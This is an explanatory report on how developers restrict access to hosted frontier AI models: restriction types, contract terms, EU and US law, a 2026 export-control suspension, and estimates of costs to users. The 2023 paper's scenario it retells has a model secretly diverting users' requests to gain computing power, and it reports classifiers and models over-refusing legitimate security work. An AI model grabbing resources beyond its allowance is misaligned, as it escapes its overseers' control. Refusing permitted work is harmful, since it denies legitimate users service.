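# Restricting access to deployed frontier AI models: the costs to legitimate users and how developers weigh them against the risk

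## Hosted AI models and the ways access to them can be restricted

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them and mostly keep them on their own or a cloud partner's computers. Users send every request to those computers over the internet, so the company can refuse some requests, suspend an account or switch a model off for everyone. It may do so to prevent misuse, such as cyberattacks or work on biological weapons, or because a government has ordered it to. All of these steps also harm people who did nothing wrong, and the company has to weigh that harm against the reduction in risk.

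The *model developer* is the company that trains a model and runs it for others. Its *customers* are the businesses, programmers and researchers who use the model or build products on it. A *restriction* is any step that limits who may use a model, what they may use it for, or how much they may use it.

### How a hosted model reaches its users

A *hosted model* runs on machines that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and users never hold a copy. The simplest way to reach one is an app or website, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai. Programmers mostly use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers.

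Cloud companies also resell models. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy access to Anthropic's Claude models through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Other people reach a model through a product that another company has built on it, and they may not know whose model it is. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) describes a combination of direct and third-party access, in which a sign-in lets people use their ChatGPT allowance inside apps such as Notion.

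Changes in access can reach users at different times depending on whether they use a model through the developer's own services or a cloud platform. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to suspend its new model Claude Fable 5 worldwide. When the order ended, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set July 1 as the date for restoring access on its own services, but could promise only that the three cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible.

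Many people now depend on access to hosted models. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported that almost 12,000 organisations now pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, up from fewer than 1,000 the year before, and that much of the company's revenue growth comes from businesses that use Claude for programming and office work. Security teams use the models to find flaws in software before attackers do. Scientists use them too, sometimes for work on sensitive subjects. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need a model that will discuss pathogens. People who test models also depend on a stable service. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that any test score for Fable 5 describes a model that may change, because Anthropic can retune its safeguards at any time.

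### Hosted and open-weight models

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the standard case for hosting models. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, which Shevlane calls structured access. This requires restrictions on how people use the model, and further controls to stop them from altering or rebuilding it to get around those restrictions.

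Some capabilities are *dual use*, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful ends, as skill at finding software flaws does. Shevlane argues that for these, no amount of disclosure lets a user achieve only the good ends, so a developer cannot simply publish the harmless parts of a model and withhold the rest. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users then either got no text or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. A developer also cannot take back published information or stop the first recipients from passing it on.

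Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, which are the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with all their data and code. A customer who adapts a model through an API still works on the developer's machines, but the developer loses control once a customer downloads the weights and can run the model elsewhere. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can go on running and sharing it. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people adopt it. People can also remove the built-in safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight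 text models that have been retrained specifically to do so.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a developer cannot reverse an open release but can still open a closed model later. They conclude that developers should set the danger thresholds for an open release more conservatively. This conclusion is somewhat more credible because the framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. They also list benefits of openness: defenders can run the model on their own equipment, sensitive data can stay on the premises, and users rely less on a few providers.

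### The 2023 list of corrections

Shevlane explained why a developer should keep the power to intervene. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out how to use that power. They started from the premise that tests before release will miss some dangers, and that others appear only later, when users find new ways to get more out of a model. Drawing on how cybersecurity teams handle incidents, they sorted the possible responses into five kinds, which most later discussion can be mapped onto.

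| Kind of restriction | What the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people, groups or places, or admit only a list of approved users | OpenAI blocked access from Italy (O'Brien and colleagues) |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests, users or applications | For a week in July 2026, subscribers could spend at most half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, though the company gave no safety reason (Anthropic) |
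| Limits on capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text a model can take in, stop customers from retraining it, reduce its autonomy | Fable 5 blocks requests to build a chain of software exploits (Anthropic) |
| Limits on uses | Forbid certain purposes, or cut the model off from other software tools | OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 prohibited spam (Shevlane) |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours (O'Brien and colleagues) |

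A developer can combine these restrictions. For example, it might withdraw a model from the public but keep it running for hospitals or emergency services. The list does not cover the planned retirement of an old model for ordinary business reasons, although the effect may be the same for a customer whose product stops working.

O'Brien and colleagues built a four-stage procedure around the list. In *preparation*, the developer works out how its model could do serious damage, sets the thresholds that will trigger a response, and decides who may order one. On this last point, they cite the cord on Toyota's production line, which any worker can pull to stop the line. One sample threshold is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. In that case, the developer would call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to safety-critical customers, and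 move everyone else to its previous model until it had fixed the problem.

During *monitoring*, the developer repeatedly tests the released model, automatically checks requests and answers, and follows user complaints and the news, while people sort real incidents from false alarms. During *execution*, the developer first contains the damage, perhaps by disabling one account, and then fixes the cause. It notifies safety-critical customers immediately so that they can switch to a backup. During *recovery*, the developer decides whether to restore service, ideally after outsiders have tested the fix. It also issues refunds and reviews what went wrong.

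One of the paper's three invented scenarios covers most of these restrictions in a single night. At one in the morning, a model starts giving irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests. When complaints pass a 3% limit, the system automatically suspends access for all but a short list of essential users, who still get strange answers. By five o'clock, the security team has concluded that someone is tampering with the requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down completely. The team later learns that the model itself had been diverting other people's requests to gain computing power for a task of its own.

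The scenarios are illustrations, and the paper includes no data on how well any of the corrections work. It also focuses on extreme harms, such as several million deaths or human extinction. A procedure suited to harms on that scale may be too blunt for a modest rise in online fraud.

Two of O'Brien and colleagues' recommendations directly affect customers. Developers should keep control of access, which includes requiring any partner that holds a copy of the weights to follow their decisions. They should also state in their agreements that they may make corrections, and require customers in critical fields to keep a backup. Any contract that guarantees a minimum uptime should include an exception for emergencies, since the developer could otherwise be pressured to switch a dangerous model back on.

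### What practice has added since

The corrections of 2023 were largely meant for emergencies, but by 2026 developers were applying restrictions continuously, mostly to single requests. They do this with *classifiers*, smaller automated systems that read requests or answers and flag those that look dangerous. Anthropic explains that the classifiers on Fable 5 block cybersecurity requests that are plainly harmful, as well as ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender. They also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the *safety margin* and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the refusals would annoy users.

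One reason for the margin is the *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock only one behaviour, which may well be harmless if the margin is wide. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. It has begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

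Instead of refusing a flagged request, a developer can pass it to a less capable model, which is called a *fallback*. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, for example, the user gets a notice and an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8. Of the restrictions described so far, a fallback burdens legitimate users least when the older model can handle their task, but it helps little when they need the stronger one.

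In the 2023 paper, lists of approved users served largely to exempt essential customers from restrictions during a crisis. They have since become a standing arrangement called *trusted access*, in which vetted users get a model with fewer restrictions. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners who do defensive security work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, describes identity checks, tiers of access and gradual release among its members' practices.

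Other parts of the 2023 programme have made less progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's written policy allowed for "full market removal" as a last resort but did not say precisely what would trigger it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote mainly for a developer that makes its own decisions, whereas the order against Fable 5 came from a government. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a classification of responses to real AI incidents, puts restrictive actions, such as halting a system in one country, in a separate category from measures that regulators impose.

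### Two errors and two claims

A developer can err by restricting something harmless or by leaving something dangerous available. Restricting a single harmless request or account is called a *false positive*. With a given classifier, the developer can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A stricter setting, for example, catches more attackers but also turns away more legitimate programmers. A better classifier can reduce both errors. The danger of leaving a model available also depends on what attackers can do without it, because a model that only helps them do what free tools already allow adds little danger. The usual measure is *marginal risk*, the harm that becomes possible only because this model is available. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk, each acceptable alone, can add up over successive releases.

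O'Brien and colleagues warn that too low a threshold for restricting a model produces frequent false alarms, which teach staff to ignore warnings or lead a company to withdraw a model unnecessarily, while too high a threshold could fail to prevent a catastrophe. They suggest a low threshold for mild steps such as filtering answers and a high one for shutdown. This is sensible, since a mistaken filter does much less harm than a mistaken shutdown, but it leaves open where to set either threshold.

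Developers argue that they need wide discretion over access because they must be able to act fast, on incomplete evidence, against dangers that nobody foresaw. Customers object that they cannot run a business on a tool that may become unavailable overnight. After the Fable 5 suspension, Ashish Tandon, founder of Indusface, complained in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* that a technology people had paid for and built into working products "was revoked inside ninety minutes".

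Shevlane anticipated a related objection, that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, and replied that open release does not really share power either. Open release lets each person use the model but gives them no say over how others use it. Giving people a real say would require governments or independent bodies to set rules for access. This is a fair argument about power, but customers worried about continuity want access that nobody can revoke, and an open-weight model meets that need better than any hosted one.

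The conflict grows as models become more widely used. When Microsoft withdrew Tay, and when Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, hardly anyone had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to become more reluctant to pull a model once many products relied on it, and feared that cautious companies would lose customers to careless ones. Their questions for further research included what concrete harm pulling a model would cause and which customers it would hurt most.

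## What contracts and laws promise to users

Under Anthropic's standard terms, the customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 had no right to get it back and very little chance of compensation. No law in the European Union or the United States gives users a general right to keep using a particular AI model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve wide powers to suspend access. European consumers do have some rights to notice, reasons and refunds. Large companies can negotiate their own contracts, which are rarely public.

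### The standard terms

Businesses and programmers who use Claude accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Individuals accept its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which has a separate version for consumers in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). OpenAI similarly has *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals in most of the world, *Europe Terms of Use* for those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and a third agreement for business customers. The current version of the business agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* includes an automated summary of the main points.

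| Contract | When the company may cut access | Notice | Refunds and limits on claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | An attack on the service or a risk to it; a breach of the rules; a legal ban; a material rise in costs; loss of a supplier. Anthropic may also end the contract for any reason | Reasonable efforts for a suspension; 30 days to end the contract without cause | No liability for a suspension; a cap of 12 months' fees on other claims |
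| OpenAI, business (from ConductAtlas) | A legal requirement, a breach, or the need to prevent harm | Reasonable efforts, in the May 2025 version from OpenAI | No refunds except where the law requires them; a cap tied to 12 months' spending |
| Anthropic, consumers, general version | A suspected breach or a legal duty; a subscription may also end for any other reason | None required | Refund for the unused period, unless the user broke the terms; a cap of six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
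| Anthropic, consumers, European version | A suspected material breach, a legal duty or an urgent security need; a subscription may also end for any other reason | None on the first three grounds; otherwise 30 days | As in the general version, with €100 in place of $100, and subject to rights that the law guarantees |
| OpenAI, consumers, general version | A breach, a legal duty, or use that could cause risk or harm | None promised for a suspension; advance notice if OpenAI discontinues a service | Refund of prepaid, unused services if OpenAI discontinues them; a cap of 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
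| OpenAI, consumers, European version | The same grounds, but OpenAI must judge them "reasonably and objectively" | Reasonable efforts to warn a user before closing an account, with exceptions | No fixed cap for consumers; the general cap applies to business use |

Google's wording is similar. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that lets Google suspend a user's access to its generative AI services for breaching its policies. In severe or repeated cases, Google may suspend the entire Google account, which for many people includes their email and files. Google promises reasonable advance notice of material changes to its services, but ConductAtlas quotes an exception for changes made for legal or regulatory reasons.

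The broadest grounds in the table are in Anthropic's business terms. A customer can follow every rule and still lose access because serving it becomes more expensive or because one of Anthropic's suppliers stops supplying Anthropic. Anthropic apparently did not rewrite these terms after the June suspension, since the version captured in October 2026 for ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* was still dated June 17, 2025. Such clauses are also common outside AI, and ConductAtlas finds them on 250 of the 343 platforms it compares.

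In June 2026 the relevant ground for restricting access was the legal ban. It clearly covers foreign customers, but it is less clear that it covers a company whose staff were all American, since the government's order did not forbid Anthropic to serve them. Anthropic could answer that it had no reliable way to tell users' nationalities apart, or that checking them would have materially raised its costs, which is a separate ground. Even if an arbitrator rejected both answers, the contract would bar the company from recovering lost profits or the cost of buying a substitute. If a company had paid Anthropic $100,000 over the past year and lost a $2 million order when its product stopped working, it could recover at most $100,000, and only if it proved some loss other than the missing profit.

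The contracts do not promise any particular model. Anthropic tells subscribers it does not guarantee that any given feature will stay available. A subscriber who signed up for Fable 5 but was left with Opus 4.8 therefore probably received what the contract required. Planned retirements of older models follow separate schedules.

OpenAI's business agreement has been more generous in some respects. Under the May 2025 version, OpenAI could end a contract early if the customer committed a serious breach and failed to fix it within 30 days, but it had no general right to do so without cause. OpenAI also promised reasonable efforts to keep an emergency suspension narrow, and a customer could leave if an update materially reduced what the service could do. But a customer who had committed to a minimum spend owed the rest immediately when the contract ended, unless the customer had ended it because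 of OpenAI's breach. The 2025 version allowed suspension to deal with a "Security Emergency", whereas ConductAtlas describes the current ground as preventing harm, which may be wider. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* also let it suspend or cancel prepaid credits.

Users would find even these limited rights hard to enforce. Anthropic's business customers must take disputes to arbitration and give up class actions. The same applies to OpenAI's consumers outside Europe, although they can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account and can still go to small claims court. Someone who pays OpenAI $20 a month could claim at most $240, and few people would bring a case alone for that amount.

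European consumers have more protection because EU law limits what a contract can take away from them. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term may be unfair if it lets a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice or serious grounds. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 lets consumers leave a digital service if a change harms their use of it more than slightly. The notice and refunds in Anthropic's European terms are in line with these rules. But the rules protect only consumers, so a freelance translator in Madrid who uses ChatGPT for work is subject to OpenAI's general cap on claims and to California law.

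### European law on access

The EU's AI Act lets the authorities cut access to a model but gives users no matching right to keep it. Under Articles 91 and 92, the European Commission can demand documents from a model developer and evaluate the model, with outside experts if it wishes. Article 93 then lets it request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk that the evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall have much the same effect, because users have no copies to return. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and may accept the developer's own commitments and make them binding. Although Article 93 calls these measures requests, under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever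 is higher. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

The developer has procedural rights in this process, including a right to put its case, but the Act gives the developer's customers no such right. A company that builds on a model can complain under Article 89 that the model's developer has broken the Act, but cutting off a customer is not in itself a breach.

The Digital Services Act gives more protection to a person whose account has been closed. Article 17 requires *hosting services*, which store information for their users, to give a clear statement of reasons when they suspend or close an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms. Under Articles 20 and 21, *online platforms*, which also spread users' content to the public, must run a free complaints system and may not leave its decisions to software alone. They must also engage with independent dispute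 bodies that a user can turn to.

AI services do not fit neatly into these categories, which lawmakers designed with social networks and online shops in mind. At the end of August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" after it passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) gives the end of December as the deadline for meeting the extra duties. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* lists the main ones, none of which requires OpenAI to keep serving anyone: the company must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo yearly independent audits and give regulators data on request.

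Articles 17 and 20 of the Digital Services Act do not apply to search engines as such, but the Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service, and the parts of it that store or share users' content may also count as hosting or as a platform. OpenAI already offers some of what those articles require. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* mentions moderation decisions and appeals, and its *Transparency Report 2025* (2025) has a section on users' means of redress. The Act probably does least for programmers, since an API that returns private answers to a customer's software is neither a search engine nor a platform in any ordinary sense. It also does little for users when a developer switches a model off for everyone, because Article 17 concerns decisions about what a particular user has posted or done.

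The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud computing services the right to switch to a competitor. The customer gives up to two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. It is debatable whether a hosted model counts as a cloud computing service under the Act, but Anthropic's European consumer terms include a switching clause with the same periods, which suggests that the company does not want to rely on being exempt. Even where the right applies, it covers the customer's data and not the model, and instructions refined for Claude may work worse elsewhere. The rules are also designed for planned moves, so they are of little use to a customer who loses access suddenly.

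The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 covers only services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers, such as online marketplaces and app stores. It requires these platforms to give a business user reasons for a suspension and 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether, with exceptions such as a legal duty to act sooner. A bank that uses a model to sort its letters is not covered, because it is not selling anything through the model developer. A shop that sells through an app inside ChatGPT might be. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to repeal the regulation, mainly because newer laws overlap with it.

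Competition law could in principle force a dominant company to supply a customer, but the test is demanding. Under the EU Court of Justice's 1998 *Bronner* judgment, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the customer and have no objective justification, and the service must be indispensable. A customer would struggle to show that a model is indispensable as long as several companies sell models of similar quality. A developer could also cite safety as its justification.

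### The June 2026 order and American law

On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, quotes the order's concern with "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The same phrase appears in section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so that section is probably the order's legal basis. It requires the government to identify such technologies and lets the Commerce Department control their export. As an interim step, the department can inform a single company that it needs a licence.

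Export law also applies inside the United States, through what is called a *deemed export*. If a company in Ohio releases controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to France. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It also explains that selective compliance is difficult because a foreign national may be behind any request that reaches a model through internal tools, automated agents or other companies' products. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

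There are several reasons to doubt that the order was lawful. A person who uses a hosted model receives its answers, not the model itself. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the Commerce Department generally treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill called the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

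The procedure is also open to question. Section 1758 requires public notice and comment before the government identifies a technology as emerging or foundational. Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The government could reply that the Act expressly allows interim controls by letter, but that reply would be valid only if the technology had already been properly identified.

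Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects to the order's purpose. It argues that the government wanted to take Fable 5 away from everyone, including Americans, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by switching the model off. In its view, the result was a licensing system for AI models with no authorizing law, formal tests or agreed thresholds. Some evidence supports this account of the purpose, since an official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. That purpose would still be hard to prove in court, because the order mentioned only foreign nationals.

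Customers would have had trouble challenging the order in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. A customer could still argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The order ended in less than three weeks, which seems to have left these questions open.

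RUSI contrasts the American approach with the European one. Ten days before the order, the White House had set up a voluntary scheme under which the government sees certain models before anyone else does, but the threshold for which models qualify is classified. The AI Act's powers to inspect models are at least published in a statute. The contrast seems right, and it also applies to the power to shut a model down. Customers in the EU can read Article 93 to find out who may ask for a withdrawal and on what grounds, while American customers in June 2026 could find out very little in advance.

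Some US states have passed or considered "right to compute" laws. Montana's 2025 law requires that government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It would not have helped in June, because a state cannot override a valid federal order. It also restricts only governments, so it gives a user no claim against a private company that closes an account. It would be more useful against a state ban on running an open-weight model at home.

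### Whether users should have a stronger claim

The most common argument for giving users a stronger claim to access is that they depend on it. In *Cut Off*, an essay from before the June order, Leicht expects AI to become central to every economy and access to the best models to become scarce and selective. In many countries, electricity and telephone companies must serve everyone in their area on published terms, because people cannot reasonably do without these services. If Leicht is right, the same reasoning could apply to AI.

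Developers can defend these terms by appealing to freedom of contract. Anthropic tells consumers in its terms that it would not offer the service on those terms without the limits on its liability. A developer liable for every customer's lost profits would have to charge much more and might hesitate to switch off a dangerous model. Customers can also keep a second supplier, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended for critical fields. This helps when one company closes an account, but less when a government may restrict several developers at once, and switching takes work even in the best case. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their data rules, their promises to their own customers and any sector regulations before switching models.

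A second argument, from RUSI, concerns power. RUSI accepts that developers have good reasons to offer different levels of access, such as the need to vet experts, but objects that nobody outside knows who sets the levels, by what criteria, or how someone refused access can object. It wants shared standards across the industry, which it thinks would also help developers resist government pressure. A developer might reply that attackers could learn what to fake from detailed public criteria. That justifies keeping some details secret, but hardly justifies having no criteria. RUSI admits that a standard would not remove government pressure, and it is hard to see how one would have stopped the June order.

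Leicht expects access to be unequal, with full access going to established firms and the few startups that can afford lawyers and lobbyists, while everyone else uses limited products. Besides being unfair, this would leave fewer people able to discover what AI is good for by trying it. Safety does justify some inequality, because a hospital's security team and an anonymous new account present different risks. A reasonable rule would therefore require developers to treat similar applicants alike, but not to give everyone the same model.

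The case for guaranteeing allied countries access became stronger in June. The order showed, RUSI notes, that the US government can cut off allied users from a frontier model overnight. RUSI expects other countries to invest in their own models or turn to open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Leicht proposes that allies bargain for access rather than receive it as a right. An ally would offer American companies cheap energy for data centres on its territory in return for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier models. A company that broke the guarantee would lose the power supply to an expensive data centre. If the US government ordered companies to break it, the government would face their anger at home.

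This might make a cut-off less likely, but it could not rule one out. A contract does not normally oblige a company to disobey its own government, and an ally might hesitate to cut the power over an interruption of a few weeks. A developer can keep a more modest promise, such as the one RUSI mentions from Microsoft, which told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services there.

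Safety is the most serious objection to any guarantee of supply. O'Brien and colleagues wanted contracts to leave developers free to act in an emergency, and a user with an enforceable right to a particular model could delay an urgent withdrawal. Even Transformer, which called the June order arbitrary, says that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. But the objection is much weaker against a right to reasons, a refund and an appeal, because a developer can switch a model off at once and provide all of these afterwards. The main exception is when giving reasons would show an attacker how the developer caught them.

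Leicht himself raises the last objection, that computing capacity is scarce. A software company can sell another licence at almost no cost, but every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could have served someone else. Leicht thinks greater efficiency does not solve this, because it makes last year's model cheap while the newest one keeps getting more expensive. A guarantee to one group of users would therefore mean longer waits or higher prices for the rest. Leicht proposes building many more data centres. Until they exist, scarcity is a good reason for usage limits and higher prices, but not for letting a developer cut off one paying customer and keep another without explanation.

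## Estimating what legitimate users lose

A refund is a poor measure of what a user has lost. A week's suspension may cost a $20-a-month subscriber nothing, because a rival model does the same job, or it may make them miss a deadline worth thousands of dollars. To estimate the loss, a developer has to work out whom the restriction affects, for how long, how much worse their best alternative is, and how much time and money they need to switch.

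### The calculation

For one user, the loss is roughly:

loss = v × s + g × (T − s) + c + p

T is the length of the restriction in days, and s is the number of days before the user has a substitute working. During those days the user loses the model's full value, v per day. After that, the user loses only g, the daily gap in value between the model and the substitute. The switching cost, c, occurs once, or twice if the user switches back. The last term, p, covers permanent harm. The developer makes this estimate separately for each group of users and adds the results.

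Suppose a firm has ten programmers, and a model makes each of them $100 a day more productive than they would be with no AI at all. The best substitute would add $90 a day each. If the developer withdraws the model for 20 working days, and the firm needs one day and $300 to switch, it loses $1,000 on the first day, $1,900 over the other 19 days and $300 on the switch, for a total of $3,200. Counting the model's full value for all 20 days would give $20,000, more than six times the actual loss.

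The next-best tool also affects marginal risk, because attackers can switch to it too. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the capability that prompted the order against Fable 5 was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, the suspension took little of that capability away from either defenders or attackers.

An estimate of the loss counts everyone who would have used the model during the restriction, including through other companies' products. The loss may last only the minute it takes to reword a question that a classifier blocked, but if a developer closes an account by mistake, it lasts until an appeal succeeds.

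Unlike the daily losses, some losses remain after access returns. A company may miss a deadline, or a researcher may have to switch models halfway through collecting a study's data. These losses are hard to predict because they depend on timing, and they can outweigh all the others. A $10,000 penalty for late delivery would quadruple the firm's loss in the example. Lost trust belongs in the user's total only if it harms the user, for example by leading them to pay for a second supplier. The developer's lost revenue is a separate item. Some harm, such as the distress of people who had grown attached to OpenAI's GPT-4o, has no obvious price.

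### Businesses and programmers

The Fable 5 suspension provided unusually good evidence on the size of the gap. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the order, comparing them with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Most of the first group moved to Opus 4.8 within a day. Fable 5 had scored 10.8 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, which suggested a substantial loss.

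Hua measured how often the programmers' proposed code changes were merged into a project within seven days and found no clear effect from losing Fable 5. The rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to the model than during the suspension (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The programmers proposed 5.0 changes a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 a day before Fable 5 came out. Hua's main explanation is that the older model could already do most of the work programmers give to an AI.

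This is good evidence that output did not collapse, but weaker evidence that nobody lost anything. Projects were already accepting about 93% of the first group's changes before the release, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% of those accepted were approved by the programmer who wrote them. Acceptance therefore shows that a programmer considered the work finished, but is weak evidence of its quality or how long it took. Some programmers may have worked longer hours to finish the same amount. The programmers had also had Fable 5 for only three days, which was too little time to build much around it.

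Fable 5 was named in 26.9% of the group's changes after access returned, down from 82.3% before the suspension. The group may not have missed it much, but Anthropic had also capped its use for part of the time after access returned.

People adjusted similarly in an earlier case, when they lost a whole service. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian programmers were less likely to release software in the first two business days after the ban but quickly recovered. Programmers relied on AI much less in 2023, so the same ban would probably do more damage today.

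Short outages are a better guide to v, because users have little time to find a substitute. Research described by Singapore Management University found that stock trading fell by roughly 10% relative to its average level during ChatGPT outages. This suggests that many investors depended on ChatGPT, but it doesn't measure their losses, since they could trade later and some of the missing trades may have been bad ones. Restrictions can also harm people who never used the model. The Italian ban widened the gap between what better- and worse-informed investors knew, according to an account of the research from Washington University in St. Louis (WashU, 2023). The effect was greatest for companies that few analysts followed.

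Switching takes longer when a company has built software on a model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that programmers made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model, and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, and the median was 39 days after it. In 94% of cases, programmers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name into it. How much they had to change depended heavily on what they had built:

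| Type of application | Share of migrations (Kim) | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts to the model | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Has the model consult a store of documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a version retrained for the customer | 2% | 14 | 693 |

Two people who read a sample of the changes classed only 40% of the genuine late moves as repairs to a working product, so the delay does not mean that four in five applications were broken for weeks. Many of the other late moves may have been in software that hardly anyone used. However, Kim could not see projects whose owners gave up, or those that switched without mentioning the old model. Some failures were also easy to miss. The software had hidden the error in about 8% of genuine moves, and one app kept answering but identified every dog breed as a golden retriever.

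The number of lines also leaves out testing, which can be most of the work. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a maker of customer-service software, replaced the model behind a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team first excluded models that failed the company's checks on privacy, licensing and cost. It then tested the remaining models for required answer format, accuracy, speed and suitable tone. Three people marked 146 answers by hand to check the automated grading.

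Verint ended up with a cheaper, faster model of equal or better quality, so the gap was zero or negative and the loss was almost entirely the work of switching. The company has to do this work roughly once a year anyway. For a customer like that, a sudden withdrawal mostly means doing the work sooner, although it also removes the time to prepare.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists obstacles to switching models that lie outside a program's code, such as losing a long conversation history or setting up permissions for a new coding tool. These obstacles deter people from switching but do not prevent it. A startup called Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

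Customers who already use several models lose less. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that applications on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies, commonly use more than one. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want a choice, and in Kim's broader sample only about 3% of moves were in software that already had a layer for swapping models. Even those customers mostly moved after the shutdown, so a developer should not assume that customers who could switch quickly will do so.

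### Security teams

Refusals are a particular problem for security teams, who have to discuss attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 real requests, all legitimate, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Three models released in 2024 answered them, and a program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals.

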